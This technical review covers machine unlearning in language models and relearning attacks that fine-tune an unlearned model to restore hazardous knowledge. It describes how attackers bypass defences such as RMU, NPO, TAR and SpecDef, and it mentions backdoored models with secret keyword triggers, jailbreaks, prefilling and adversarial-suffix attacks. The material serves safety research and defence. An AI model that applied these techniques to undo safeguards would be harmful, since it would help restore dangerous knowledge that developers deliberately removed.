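# Training language models to resist relearning: adversarial, meta-learned and sharpness-aware unlearning

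## Unlearning, relearning attacks, and the difference between suppressing and removing knowledge

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For a large language model, the data are usually text, such as someone's medical records, a copyrighted novel or research papers on dangerous viruses. A known weakness of these methods is that a little further training often restores the supposedly unlearned knowledge. Several research groups have responded by simulating an attacker during unlearning, so that the finished model better resists real attacks. It is much less clear whether a model that resists them has lost the knowledge or still contains it in a form that is harder to recover.

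Research on unlearning began with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites both statutes as a motive for unlearning. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites copyright lawsuits as another. Safety is the most important motive for the study of relearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes unlearning as a defence against people who want help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Developers normally train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the refusal. A model without the knowledge could not provide it even if jailbroken.

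In principle, a developer can unlearn data exactly by setting aside the *forget set* (the data whose influence should be removed) and training a new model on everything else. This is far too expensive for a modern language model, so practical methods instead adjust the existing model's weights with a short round of fine-tuning. They aim to produce a model that behaves like the retrained one, which the field treats as the ideal when defining success.

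### The objective and four base methods

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, or as its internal processing of that text changes. The retain loss rises if the model changes on the *retain set*, a second body of data on which its performance should stay the same. The number λ sets the weight of the retain loss. Without the retain loss, the problem is trivial because, as Zhang and colleagues remark, a model can in a sense forget very well by answering "I don't know" to everything.

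**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. It lowers the probability π_θ(x) that the model gives to each text x in the forget set by minimising the average of log π_θ(x). This average has no lower bound, and the gradient stays about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the text, so the weights keep changing. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse.

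**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) is their repair. It compares the current probability of a forget-set text with the probability that the original model gave it, π_ref(x), and minimises the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + (π_θ(x) / π_ref(x))^β)

where β is a positive constant. Write r for the ratio of the two probabilities. Differentiating gives the gradient of gradient ascent times a factor 2r^β / (1 + r^β), which equals 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes improbable. Examples that the model has already unlearned therefore stop pulling on the weights. As β goes to 0 the factor stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

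**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) changes a model's activations, the vectors its layers compute as it reads text. For each token t of a forget-set text, it minimises ‖h(t) − c·u‖², where h(t) is the activation at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction and c is a scaling constant. A retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. The later layers then receive something close to noise on hazardous topics.

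**Circuit breaking** also changes activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed it to interrupt harmful output in general in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, and they considered RMU's random target neither necessary nor optimal. Their loss is the cosine similarity between the new and original activations, with negative values set to zero. The loss reaches zero once the two vectors are orthogonal, so training pushes the activation away from its original direction without specifying a new one. The weighting shifts gradually from this loss to the retain loss during training.

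All four forget losses depend on output probabilities or on activations for particular texts. None contains a term for whether the weights still store the facts, which leaves the model vulnerable to relearning.

### Benchmarks

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published with their proposal. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. It is a proxy because its questions cover the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge and contain no hazardous instructions. Experts wrote the questions, then screened out sensitive and export-controlled material. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry in the version in current use.

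Researchers usually pair WMDP with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to check what else the model has lost. Li and colleagues reported that CUT, a close relative of RMU that pushes activations in a computed direction instead of a random one, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the unlearned material, fell sharply.

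Two further benchmarks come from the privacy and copyright side. TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), contains 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all the authors and then tries to unlearn a few of them. Since the authors do not exist, no model has met them in pretraining, and a reference model that never saw the forget set takes only another fine-tuning run. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" of the field. MUSE uses real text, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Lee and colleagues score a model on six criteria:

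- whether it repeats the text word for word
- whether it answers questions about the content
- whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data
- how much general usefulness survives
- how the method copes with large forget sets
- how it copes with repeated requests

Resistance to further training is not on the list. WMDP and MUSE both remain in use, for instance in *UnlearningSoup* (2026).

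### Relearning, and how to measure it

A *relearning attack* trains an unlearned model further, usually on little data, to try to bring back the unlearned knowledge. It can help distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that only suppresses it, since both can score 25% on WMDP.

In *suppression*, the knowledge is still in the weights, and unlearning has only stopped it from reaching the output. In *removal*, the weights no longer store the knowledge, and restoring it is about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. A defender may also make suppression harder to undo, perhaps much harder, while the knowledge remains stored. This can be called *hardened suppression*, and it can easily look like removal in a test that uses only a modest attack.

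Comparing attacks across models calls for a common scale, since models start from different scores and lose different amounts in unlearning. The *recovered share* is the accuracy that the attack regains divided by the accuracy that unlearning took away:

recovered share = (after attack − unlearned) / (original − unlearned)

If a model scores 70% before unlearning, 30% afterward and 60% after an attack, the attack has regained 30 of the 40 lost points, so the recovered share is 75%.

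The figure leaves out how long the attacker trained and on what data. A high share proves little if the attacker trained on the facts in the test, because the training may have taught them again. It is informative when the attacker's data could not have supplied the answers. Deeb and Roger designed a test like this in 2024, training the attacked model on some facts and testing it on others. A low share is ambiguous too, since a longer or better-chosen attack might have raised it.

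### Why ordinary unlearning came to look like suppression

Early evidence suggested that unlearning removed knowledge rather than suppressing it. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's activations. On the unlearned models, the probes did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers took this as a sign that their method did more than mask the knowledge. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded against the original 34-billion-parameter Yi model in under 50 steps but had not succeeded against the unlearned version after 2,500, though this was a qualitative trial on one prompt from each of two subject areas. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not prevent relearning in models with open weights.

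Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, then examined RMU and NPO with full access to the models' internals. They recovered most of the supposedly unlearned capability, in some cases after brief training on text that had almost nothing to do with the hazardous topics. Such text cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. They concluded that unlearning methods "primarily obscure knowledge rather than eliminate it", much as refusal training does.

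The results from Łucki and colleagues also weaken the earlier argument from probes. RMU again largely resisted their attempts to read answers from the model's intermediate layers, but other methods recovered the knowledge from the same model. A failed probe therefore shows only that the knowledge can't be read in that place and format, not that it is gone. NPO resisted better than RMU overall but reduced general ability more, and they saw this as a possible sign of deeper unlearning. They tested only two unlearning methods on one 7-billion-parameter model, so they could not rule out that some other method removes knowledge.

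Newer measurements of the standard methods look similar. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B and attacked the result by fine-tuning on four fifths of the forget set. They measured recovery on the remaining fifth, chosen to share as little information as possible with the rest. The recovered shares below are calculated from their accuracies. "Years" is a set of questions about the dates of twentieth-century events.

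| Forget set | Original | After RMU | After attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |

Here too, RMU removed a good part of the model's general ability. MMLU fell from 65.1% to 52.8% in the cybersecurity run, and the attack undid most of the protection. The lower share for biology shows that the figure depends on the subject, even when the method and type of attack are the same.

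The most resistant combination of methods that Xiao and colleagues tried did far better, with recovered shares of 18%, 9% and 12% on the three sets. This is good news for a defender, but it could mean either that the knowledge was removed or that it was suppressed in a way that is harder to undo and the attack stopped too early to recover it.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey the literature up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. They distinguish methods that only change behaviour, methods that weaken the internal representation of the knowledge, and methods that achieve "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. They find no method that achieves true forgetting in any of the families they review. Their standard is stricter than removal as defined above, which depends only on how hard it is to recover the knowledge. A method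 could fail their standard and still stop most attackers.

### The attacker

How much the difference between suppressing and removing knowledge matters depends on who has the model's weights. If a company keeps them on its own servers and sells access, outsiders can send prompts and perhaps fine-tune the model through an interface the company controls. Li and colleagues mainly had this setting in mind, where the company can apply unlearning again after a customer fine-tunes the model and before serving it. In this setting, suppression may be enough against a casual user, though Shankar and colleagues doubt that it holds against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that gets around it.

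Research on relearning assumes a stronger attacker, one who has the weights and can train them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this. The developer cannot monitor how downloaded copies are used or recall them. The attacker's training data may be part of the forget set, related documents from the public internet, or only unrelated text.

Unlearning can only defend against attackers with limited compute. Someone with the money and data to pretrain a language model has no need to attack one, and with enough training almost any model will learn almost anything, whatever an earlier developer removed. The most an unlearning method can do is make recovering knowledge take about as much training as learning it from scratch. A realistic attacker has far less compute than pretraining took, perhaps a few GPUs for some hours or days, and the defence succeeds if that budget runs out before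 the knowledge is recovered.

This attacker also acts after the defender. A defender who trains against a simulated attacker, whether by perturbing activations, perturbing weights or running short bouts of fine-tuning, must choose the simulation's strength and form before releasing the model. The person who downloads the model then chooses the data, learning rate and number of steps, and can try again if the first choice fails.

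## Theory: what training against a simulated attacker can guarantee

Defences against relearning start from the objective given earlier, a forget loss plus λ times a retain loss, and make one change. The defender computes the forget loss on the model as it stands after a simulated attack. Write A for the set of attacks that the defender simulates, a for one of them, and a(θ) for the model that attack a produces from weights θ. The defender can then prepare for the worst attack in the set or for the average one:

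worst case: minimise over θ the value of max over a in A of L_forget(a(θ)) + λ · L_retain(θ)

average case: minimise over θ the value of mean over a in A of L_forget(a(θ)) + λ · L_retain(θ)

The worst-case form comes from adversarial training, a technique for making classifiers withstand inputs altered to cause mistakes. In the inner step of each round, the simulated attacker looks for the attack that best restores the knowledge. In the outer step, the defender adjusts the weights so that this attack restores less of it.

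### Three sets of attacks

The three families of methods differ mainly in A. In latent adversarial training, the simulated attacker adds a vector δ of limited length to the model's activations at chosen layers, without changing its weights. A real relearning attacker does change the weights, so the simulation matches the real attack only indirectly. It covers an attacker who changes only the layers below the perturbed one, if these changes shift that layer's activations by less than the limit. It does not cover an attacker who retrains the layers above, because the defender trained those layers to handle unusual inputs, not changes to their own weights.

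Sharpness-aware methods perturb the weights directly. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write a relearning attack as a change δ to the unlearned weights and assume that the attacker's loss is the forget loss with its sign reversed. The worst-case problem is then

minimise over θ the value of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

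where ρ is the perturbation radius, which they keep small. They usually measure the length of δ as ordinary Euclidean distance. A solution is a flat minimum of the forget loss, since the loss has to stay low everywhere within distance ρ.

Meta-learned methods come closest to the real threat because their A consists of short fine-tuning runs. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) use the average-case form for Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), their method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They sample several runs for each update of the defender's weights and assume an attacker who can fine-tune for, for example, 500 steps.

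### What a perfect solution would guarantee

Suppose a defender solved the worst-case problem exactly and the largest forget loss over A was some low value c. No attack in A could then raise the forget loss above c. With weight perturbations, this is a fairly strong guarantee because it doesn't depend on the attacker's data. If an attacker runs gradient descent for n steps with learning rate η, and no gradient is longer than G, the weights move at most n·η·G. Any run shorter than ρ/(η·G) steps therefore stays inside the radius ρ and cannot raise the forget loss above c.

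However, fine-tuning can quickly move the weights outside the radius this guarantee covers. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, even if the gradient is small. For a model with 8 billion weights and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one step can therefore cover a distance of about 0.9 (√(8 × 10⁹) × 10⁻⁵). If the defender had trained against a radius of 0.5, the guarantee would no longer apply after that step.

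The guaranteed radius is also always smaller than the distance that unlearning moved the weights. Once ρ exceeds that distance, the set A includes an attack that restores the original model, which still contains the forget-set knowledge, so no defence can pass. Fine-tuning runs have a similar limit, since any model would learn the facts from a long enough run on the right data.

A perfect solution to the average-case problem guarantees less. If 95 of 100 possible attacks leave a model at 25% on WMDP, the level of guessing, and the other five bring it back to 65%, the average is 27%, which looks like near-total resistance. But an attacker who can try several learning rates needs to find only one of those five to bring the model back to 65%.

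In practice, nobody solves either problem exactly. Fan and colleagues replace the search for the worst weight change with a single gradient step. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate how the defender's weights affect the outcome of each fine-tuning run, because differentiating through the whole run may not be feasible. They also found that the choice of forget loss mattered a great deal. When they maximised the attacker's own prediction loss, the defence disrupted only the first few steps of the simulated run, and the attacker soon recovered. Trained models may therefore fall well short of the guarantee, even inside A.

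### What it leaves open

Everything outside A remains open, including any longer runs, other learning rates and other data that A left out, and attacks that involve no training. Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreak prompts, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since someone who runs a model on their own machine can easily manipulate its prompts or internal representations.

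A less obvious gap is that both published forms compute the retain loss on the model before the attack, so the objective doesn't require the model to remain useful afterward. A model that stops working as soon as anyone trains it would satisfy the objective perfectly, even if its weights stored every fact in the forget set.

The largest gap is that the new objective, like those of the four base methods, has no term for what the weights store. Two models that behave alike under every attack in A have the same loss, even if one stores the facts and the other doesn't.

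### A toy model

The following toy model is an illustration, far simpler than any real network. A model stores a hundred facts. Fact i has a strength k_i, and all the facts pass through one shared gate, g. The output for fact i is

max(0, g) · k_i

and the model knows the fact if the output is 0.5 or more. Before unlearning, g and all the k_i equal 1. The size of an attack is the total amount by which it changes these 101 numbers.

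The simplest way to unlearn is suppression, which sets g to 0. Every output falls to 0, so the model fails a test on any of the facts. But an attacker who raises g by 0.5 gets all hundred back, including facts the attacker never knew.

Suppose the defender trains against every change to the gate smaller than 1. For the defence to hold, g + 1 must be at most 0.5, so training lowers g to −0.5. The result is hardened suppression, in which the attacker must raise g by 1.0, twice as much as before, but opening the gate still restores all hundred facts because training never changed the k_i.

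To remove the facts, the defender leaves the gate open at 1 and sets every k_i to 0. An attacker can teach the model one fact again by raising its k_i by 0.5, which leaves the other 99 at 0. To recover all 100, the attacker has to know what the facts are and raise each k_i separately, a total change of 50, or about 13 if they also open the gate wider.

| Model | g | Each k_i | Change that restores the attacked fact | Other facts that return with it |
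|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 99 |
| Hardened suppression | −0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 99 |
| Removal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Hardened suppression looks twice as strong as removal on the attacked fact, so an evaluation that trained and tested the model on the same facts would wrongly rank hardened suppression above removal.

Training against the attacker can go wrong in the same way. Suppose A contains all changes smaller than 1, to the strengths as well as the gate. The model with hardened suppression survives every attack in A, but a change of 0.5 is enough to restore one fact in the model with removal. The worst-case objective therefore gives the better score to the model that still stores everything. This holds even for the exact solution.

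An evaluator can distinguish the two models only by testing the other 99 facts. If the evaluator gradually increases the size of an attack on the gate, the untrained facts in the hardened model stay at 0 until the change reaches 1.0, and then all return together. In the model with removal, they never return, however large the change. Real facts are less independent than these, since learning one fact about a virus may legitimately help a model answer a question about another.

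### When the attacker's gradient vanishes

So far the attacker could change any number by any amount. An attacker who fine-tunes the model follows the gradient instead, which makes hardened suppression look even stronger in the toy model. When g is below 0, a small change to g has no effect on any output, so the gradient on g is zero. The gradient on each k_i equals max(0, g), which is also zero. At g = −0.5, fine-tuning therefore changes nothing, regardless of the data, the learning rate or the number of steps. Yet the model has lost no knowledge, and anyone who raises g by 1.0 by hand recovers all of it.

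Researchers who study adversarial inputs call this problem gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Some defences make a classifier's gradient useless to the attacker without making the classifier any less vulnerable. Attacks that rely on the gradient then fail, but other ways of finding a harmful input still work. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) for the finding that such defences are easy to defeat.

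Gradient masking can mislead the defender too, since the simulated attackers in this field also follow gradients. In the toy model, such an attacker would stop making progress as soon as g fell just below 0, so the defender would have no reason to push further and would never reach g = −0.5. The defence would appear complete, but a change of barely more than 0.5 would undo it. The single-step attack used by Fan and colleagues isn't defined at such a point, because it divides by the length of the gradient, which they assume is not zero.

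Gradients in a real network are seldom exactly zero, but very small ones have much the same effect. Rosati and colleagues tracked gradients while attacking models that other groups had defended. With three of the methods, including NPO, the failed attacks had entered a phase of small gradients in which the loss stopped changing. This resembles the closed gate, but it doesn't show that the facts were still stored in the models.

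They also tested for another kind of masking, in which the gradients are too noisy to follow. If noise were the obstacle, averaging gradients over more examples should help the attacker, but it made no real difference for most defended models. The exception was Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. The usual attack at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ had failed on it, but with averaging and a larger batch, the model scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions in about 200 steps. So an attack can stall because of optimisation problems even when a model has little hidden knowledge to recover.

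### Slowing the attacker's training

A defender might also try to guarantee that the attacker's training is slow. The model would then withstand any attack that runs out of compute before reaching dangerous weights, even if those weights are close to the model's own. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues' workshop paper *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* describes this as a lock on all further training. Rosati and colleagues later develop the theory in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* and prove that attackers can bypass this defence.

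The argument depends on curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, and each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in a given direction by 1 − η·c, where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature in that direction. If η·c is greater than 2, the error grows with each step and training diverges. The direction with the highest curvature, L, therefore limits the learning rate to 2/L. At that learning rate, progress in a direction with a much smaller curvature m takes a number of steps roughly proportional to L/m. A defender can therefore slow the attacker in all other directions by making the curvature in one direction extremely high.

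For losses that aren't simple bowls, the paper relies on two standard results. Write D for the distance from the starting weights to the solution. Then gradient descent brings the gradient below ε within

L² · D² / ε² steps

and Nesterov's accelerated method, the best possible of its kind, brings a bowl-shaped (convex) loss within ε of its minimum in

√(2 · L · D² / ε) − 1 steps.

Multiplying L by 100 raises the first number 10,000-fold and the second about tenfold. The proofs show that this many steps are enough, not that fewer would fail. A large L therefore removes the attacker's guarantee of a fast run but doesn't prove that any particular run must be slow. The limit on the learning rate is a stronger obstacle.

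A defender has few other options in this framework. They could look for starting weights from which training gets stuck in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks and very hard to find. They could also increase the distance D by moving the weights far from any solution. Rosati and colleagues doubt that this helps, because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks and earlier attempts to increase it by gradient ascent failed.

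They raise the curvature by using the fact that a network's layers multiply one another. In a chain of four single-number layers, the output is d · c · b · a · x, where x is the input. Multiplying b by 10,000 and dividing c by 10,000 leaves the output unchanged for every input. But the second derivative with respect to a and c is d · b · x, so it becomes 10,000 times as large.

The paper's main theorem on curvature extends this to weight matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. The theorem assumes that part of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, can be written as a product A·B·C in which B is one of the network's weight matrices. The largest singular value of the Hessian is then at least

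σ_r(A) · σ₁(B) · σ_s(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of a matrix, σ_r and σ_s are the r-th and s-th largest, and the two cosines measure how well the directions of the three matrices line up. L is at least as large as this quantity. Inflating one weight matrix therefore inflates L, provided that the cosines aren't close to zero.

The resulting method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor α and follows each of these layers with a new one that reverses the effect. It requires no training and takes under 15 seconds to modify ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. Even with α set to a billion, no benchmark score changed by more than a point.

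Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through ELM, another group's unlearning method. They then attacked the model by training it on WMDP biology questions at five learning rates. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60% accuracy on held-out questions after an average of 26 to 120 steps, depending on the rate. With α at 10,000, every run diverged, usually within about ten steps, and accuracy ended at around 20%. They count a run as diverged when the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, doubles. They treat divergence as a successful defence because an attacker wants a working model.

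A Llama model that had never gone through unlearning gave almost the same result. Its knowledge was fully available at the start, when it answered about half of the biology questions correctly, but at α = 10,000 it still broke down under every attack. It resisted further training even though its knowledge had been neither removed nor suppressed. This shows in a real language model that the difficulty of further training need not be evidence of what the weights store.

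### How an attacker gets around it

The paper's other two theorems set limits on this kind of defence. The first concerns changes that raise a network's curvature without bound while keeping its outputs the same. It assumes that inputs have limited size and that the activation functions and their derivatives don't amplify them much, which is roughly true of standard networks. Under these assumptions, the extra curvature can come only from the weight matrices.

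The second theorem shows how an attacker can undo this. If a matrix has a largest singular value of M, the attacker can factor it into two matrices with largest singular values of r and M/r. The larger of these two values is smallest when both equal √M. With k matrices, the largest singular value falls to the k-th root of M. For a network with n layers, this adds at most (k − 1)·n layers, so the model grows in proportion to k.

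This trade-off favours the attacker. In an experiment on a single deformed layer of the Llama model, the attacker needed one additional layer to restore training when α was 100,000, two when it was a million and three when it was a billion, so the defender had to multiply α by 10,000 to make the attacker add two more layers. The attack worked whenever the k-th root of α was about 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000.

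The attack takes more resources when the defender deforms every layer. Rosati and colleagues did this to the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, with α at 10 million. The attacker then had to make the deformed model about ten times as large, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. An attacker with a modest budget could still afford this. An attacker who recognises SpecDef may be able to avoid the extra computation by multiplying each inserted layer back into its neighbour, which recovers the original matrix. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend such methods against accidental misuse rather than determined attackers.

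### What this means for simulated attackers

Rosati and colleagues' theorems apply to defences that keep the model's outputs the same and raise its curvature, whereas unlearning changes the outputs on purpose. The theorems therefore don't support the paper's broader claim that its attack works against any method that tries to maximise the attacker's training time. An appendix takes the narrower view. Rosati and colleagues measured the weight matrices of models trained with TAR, a sharpness-aware version of NPO and several other methods, and found singular values close to those of the base model. These methods evidently don't work by raising curvature in this way. In the paper's words, the framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class", but it also doesn't guarantee that they work.

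Sharpness-aware unlearning aims for a flat forget loss. Fan and colleagues argue that low curvature protects the model because small changes to the weights then have little effect. Rosati and colleagues in effect counter that a flat landscape lets the attacker take larger steps. Both can be right, because an attacker with a small learning rate may make almost no progress on a flat surface that one with a larger rate crosses easily, unless steep directions elsewhere in the network make the larger steps diverge. The appendix suggests that existing defences resist relearning because of flat regions specific to the harmful data. As evidence, the authors report that a small increase in curvature undid most of these defences. They consider this explanation the most consistent with their measurements, but they have not proved it.

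Slow relearning is hard to interpret because the step counts above depend on the curvature L and the distance D, and neither measures stored knowledge. Removing the facts might increase D, but so does closing a gate further, and SpecDef can raise L while leaving the facts in place. If an attacker needs 500 steps where 50 used to be enough, we can't tell from the step count alone whether the facts were removed.

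## Developers' experiments with latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies latent adversarial training, the family of methods that perturbs activations, to three problems that ordinary fine-tuning handles badly: jailbreaks, hidden backdoors and unwanted knowledge. Earlier researchers had tried latent adversarial training on image classifiers and language models. To remove unwanted knowledge, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues added it to existing unlearning methods, then ran a short relearning attack on the resulting models.

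### One round of training

Take a passage from the forget set with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on. The lower layers of the model turn it into activations h, and the upper layers turn h into a probability for each next token. The simulated attacker moves first, adding a vector δ to h and adjusting it until the model predicts the passage as well as possible:

minimise over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the sum over j of −log P(t_j | h + δ)

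The weights stay fixed during this search. The attacker takes a gradient step on δ, shrinks δ back to length ε if it has grown too long, and repeats. The defender then leaves δ in place and updates the weights so that the model fails to predict the passage even with this help:

minimise over θ the sum over j of −log(1 − P(t_j | h + δ)) + retain loss

The retain loss is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, without perturbation. Each batch gets a new δ, and the finished model runs without one.

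Sheshadri and colleagues call the method in this formula gradient ascent, but its forget loss has a lower bound, unlike the loss in plain gradient ascent. For a token with probability p, the loss −log(1 − p) is 2.3 at p = 0.9, about 0.1 at p = 0.1 and zero at p = 0. Its gradient with respect to the token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is p, so tokens that the model has already unlearned have almost no effect on the weight updates, as in NPO.

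They also combined the perturbations with RMU. The attacker still tries to make the model predict the hazardous text, but the defender now minimises ‖h + δ − c·u‖², the squared distance between the perturbed activation and RMU's random target, with c set to 6.5. The two objectives are no longer exact opposites, since improving the predictions doesn't necessarily move the activation away from the target.

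The choice of layer and the size of the perturbation strongly affect the results. In most of their experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spread evenly through the network, each with its own limit ε, chosen by trying several values. With RMU, they got the best results by perturbing only the layer just before the one where RMU sets its target. When they perturbed the layer before that, they had to use a smaller ε, because otherwise the attacker was so strong that the model never unlearned anything.

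### Targeted and untargeted attackers

The attacker described above is *targeted*, meaning it steers the model toward a particular unwanted output. Earlier work on latent adversarial training mostly used an *untargeted* attacker, which is optimized only to raise the model's loss on the desired output.

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks hardly matters for unlearning by gradient ascent. The model is trained to give the forget-set text a low probability, so an attacker who disrupts that behaviour makes the text more probable. The distinction matters more for RMU, because an untargeted attacker could push the activation away from the random target in any direction, including many that restore no knowledge. The defender might therefore train the model to resist harmless perturbations.

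Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted latent adversarial training only on jailbreaks, not on unlearning. The untargeted version did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against an automated search for adversarial suffixes and against "prefilling", where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

### Why perturb activations?

A developer can't list every prompt that might bring the knowledge back. But every prompt acts through the model's activations, so a model that withstands all changes to them of size ε or less should also withstand unforeseen prompts whose effects stay within that limit. Sheshadri and colleagues add that activations represent concepts more abstractly than words do, and hypothesise that training at this level might remove the circuitry behind an unwanted behaviour, not just block some of the ways to trigger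 it.

The developers' backdoor experiments support the claim about unlisted attacks, because the defence worked against triggers it had not encountered in training. They took five models that another group had trained to become harmful whenever a secret keyword appeared in the prompt, and fine-tuned them on prompts without the keyword to give harmless answers. They then tested the models with the keyword present, using a reward model that gives higher scores to safer answers. The models' average scores ranged from −12.7 to −1.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, and from 0.0 to 2.8 when the developers added perturbations to the same fine-tuning.

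A keyword changes only what the model reads, though, so this result is at best indirect evidence about an attacker who fine-tunes it.

Latent adversarial training also takes less compute than simulating fine-tuning, which requires the defender to train a copy of the model, with its billions of weights, for dozens or hundreds of steps and then discard it. An activation perturbation contains only a few thousand numbers per token, and a handful of gradient steps can find a useful one. With six steps, each update takes about seven passes through the model instead of one.

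Searching for adversarial prompts also takes a lot of compute. In the jailbreak experiments, R2D2, a defence that searches for adversarial suffixes during training, used 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training, compared with nine times as many for refusal training with latent perturbations. Every training run in the paper except R2D2 finished within 12 hours on a single GPU.

### Unlearning tested by prompting

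In their first unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make models forget the Harry Potter books. They started with an existing method that rewrites the books with generic names and details and fine-tunes the model on the result. They added a loss that pushes the model away from the original text, and then latent perturbations that help the model predict that text. GPT-4 scored each trained model from 0 to 1 on how much its continuations of Harry Potter prompts showed knowledge of the books.

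The original Llama-2 chat model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.533. Unlearning lowered the score to 0.042 without perturbations and to 0.027 with them. Perturbations helped most when the prompt included a summary of the series, lowering the score from 0.116 to 0.039. They also lowered scores for prompts in Spanish, a jailbreak prompt and prompts containing the opening lines of the first book. However, they reduced the MMLU score from 45.6% to 43.9%, compared with 46.7% for the original model.

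The perturbations clearly helped, but ordinary unlearning had already produced most of the effect. Their benefit also depended on the training set-up. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a limit on δ that accounts for activations varying much more in some directions than others. At the same time, they restricted training to low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weight matrices. With both changes, the perturbations lowered the score on the summary test only from 0.130 to 0.119. The researchers didn't separate the effects of the two changes.

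Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method, latent adversarial unlearning, in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*. They add a perturbation at layer 4, limit its Euclidean length, optimise it for six steps and then update the weights with the perturbation in place. They apply the method to gradient ascent and NPO, and call the resulting versions AdvGA and AdvNPO.

They tested both on RWKU, a benchmark in which a model must forget real people, such as Stephen King, while remembering related facts. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply. Averaged over ten people, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model scored 76.9 on the forgotten material before unlearning, 40.3 after NPO and 15.5 after AdvNPO. The corresponding scores on neighbouring facts were 87.6, 75.1 and 63.3, so AdvNPO removed more of both the targeted material and the neighbouring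 knowledge than NPO did.

AdvNPO had almost no side effects on general ability, as Yuan and colleagues report, but their claim does not hold for all their models. With Llama-3.1 and no retain loss, gradient ascent lowered the factual accuracy score from 61.2 to 48.7, whereas AdvGA lowered it to 28.8.

They tested robustness by searching for strings of nonsense tokens that, when added to a question, made an unlearned model answer it correctly. In one example, a model trained to forget Stephen King answered that his family had settled in Stratford, Connecticut, when he was 11. With the nonsense string attached, it gave the right answer, Durham, Maine. The attack raised the scores of models unlearned with ordinary NPO nearly twice as much as those of AdvNPO models.

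This experiment is good evidence that latent perturbations make prompt attacks harder. But the attacker never updates the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't test relearning, though others may cite it as evidence of "robust unlearning" in general.

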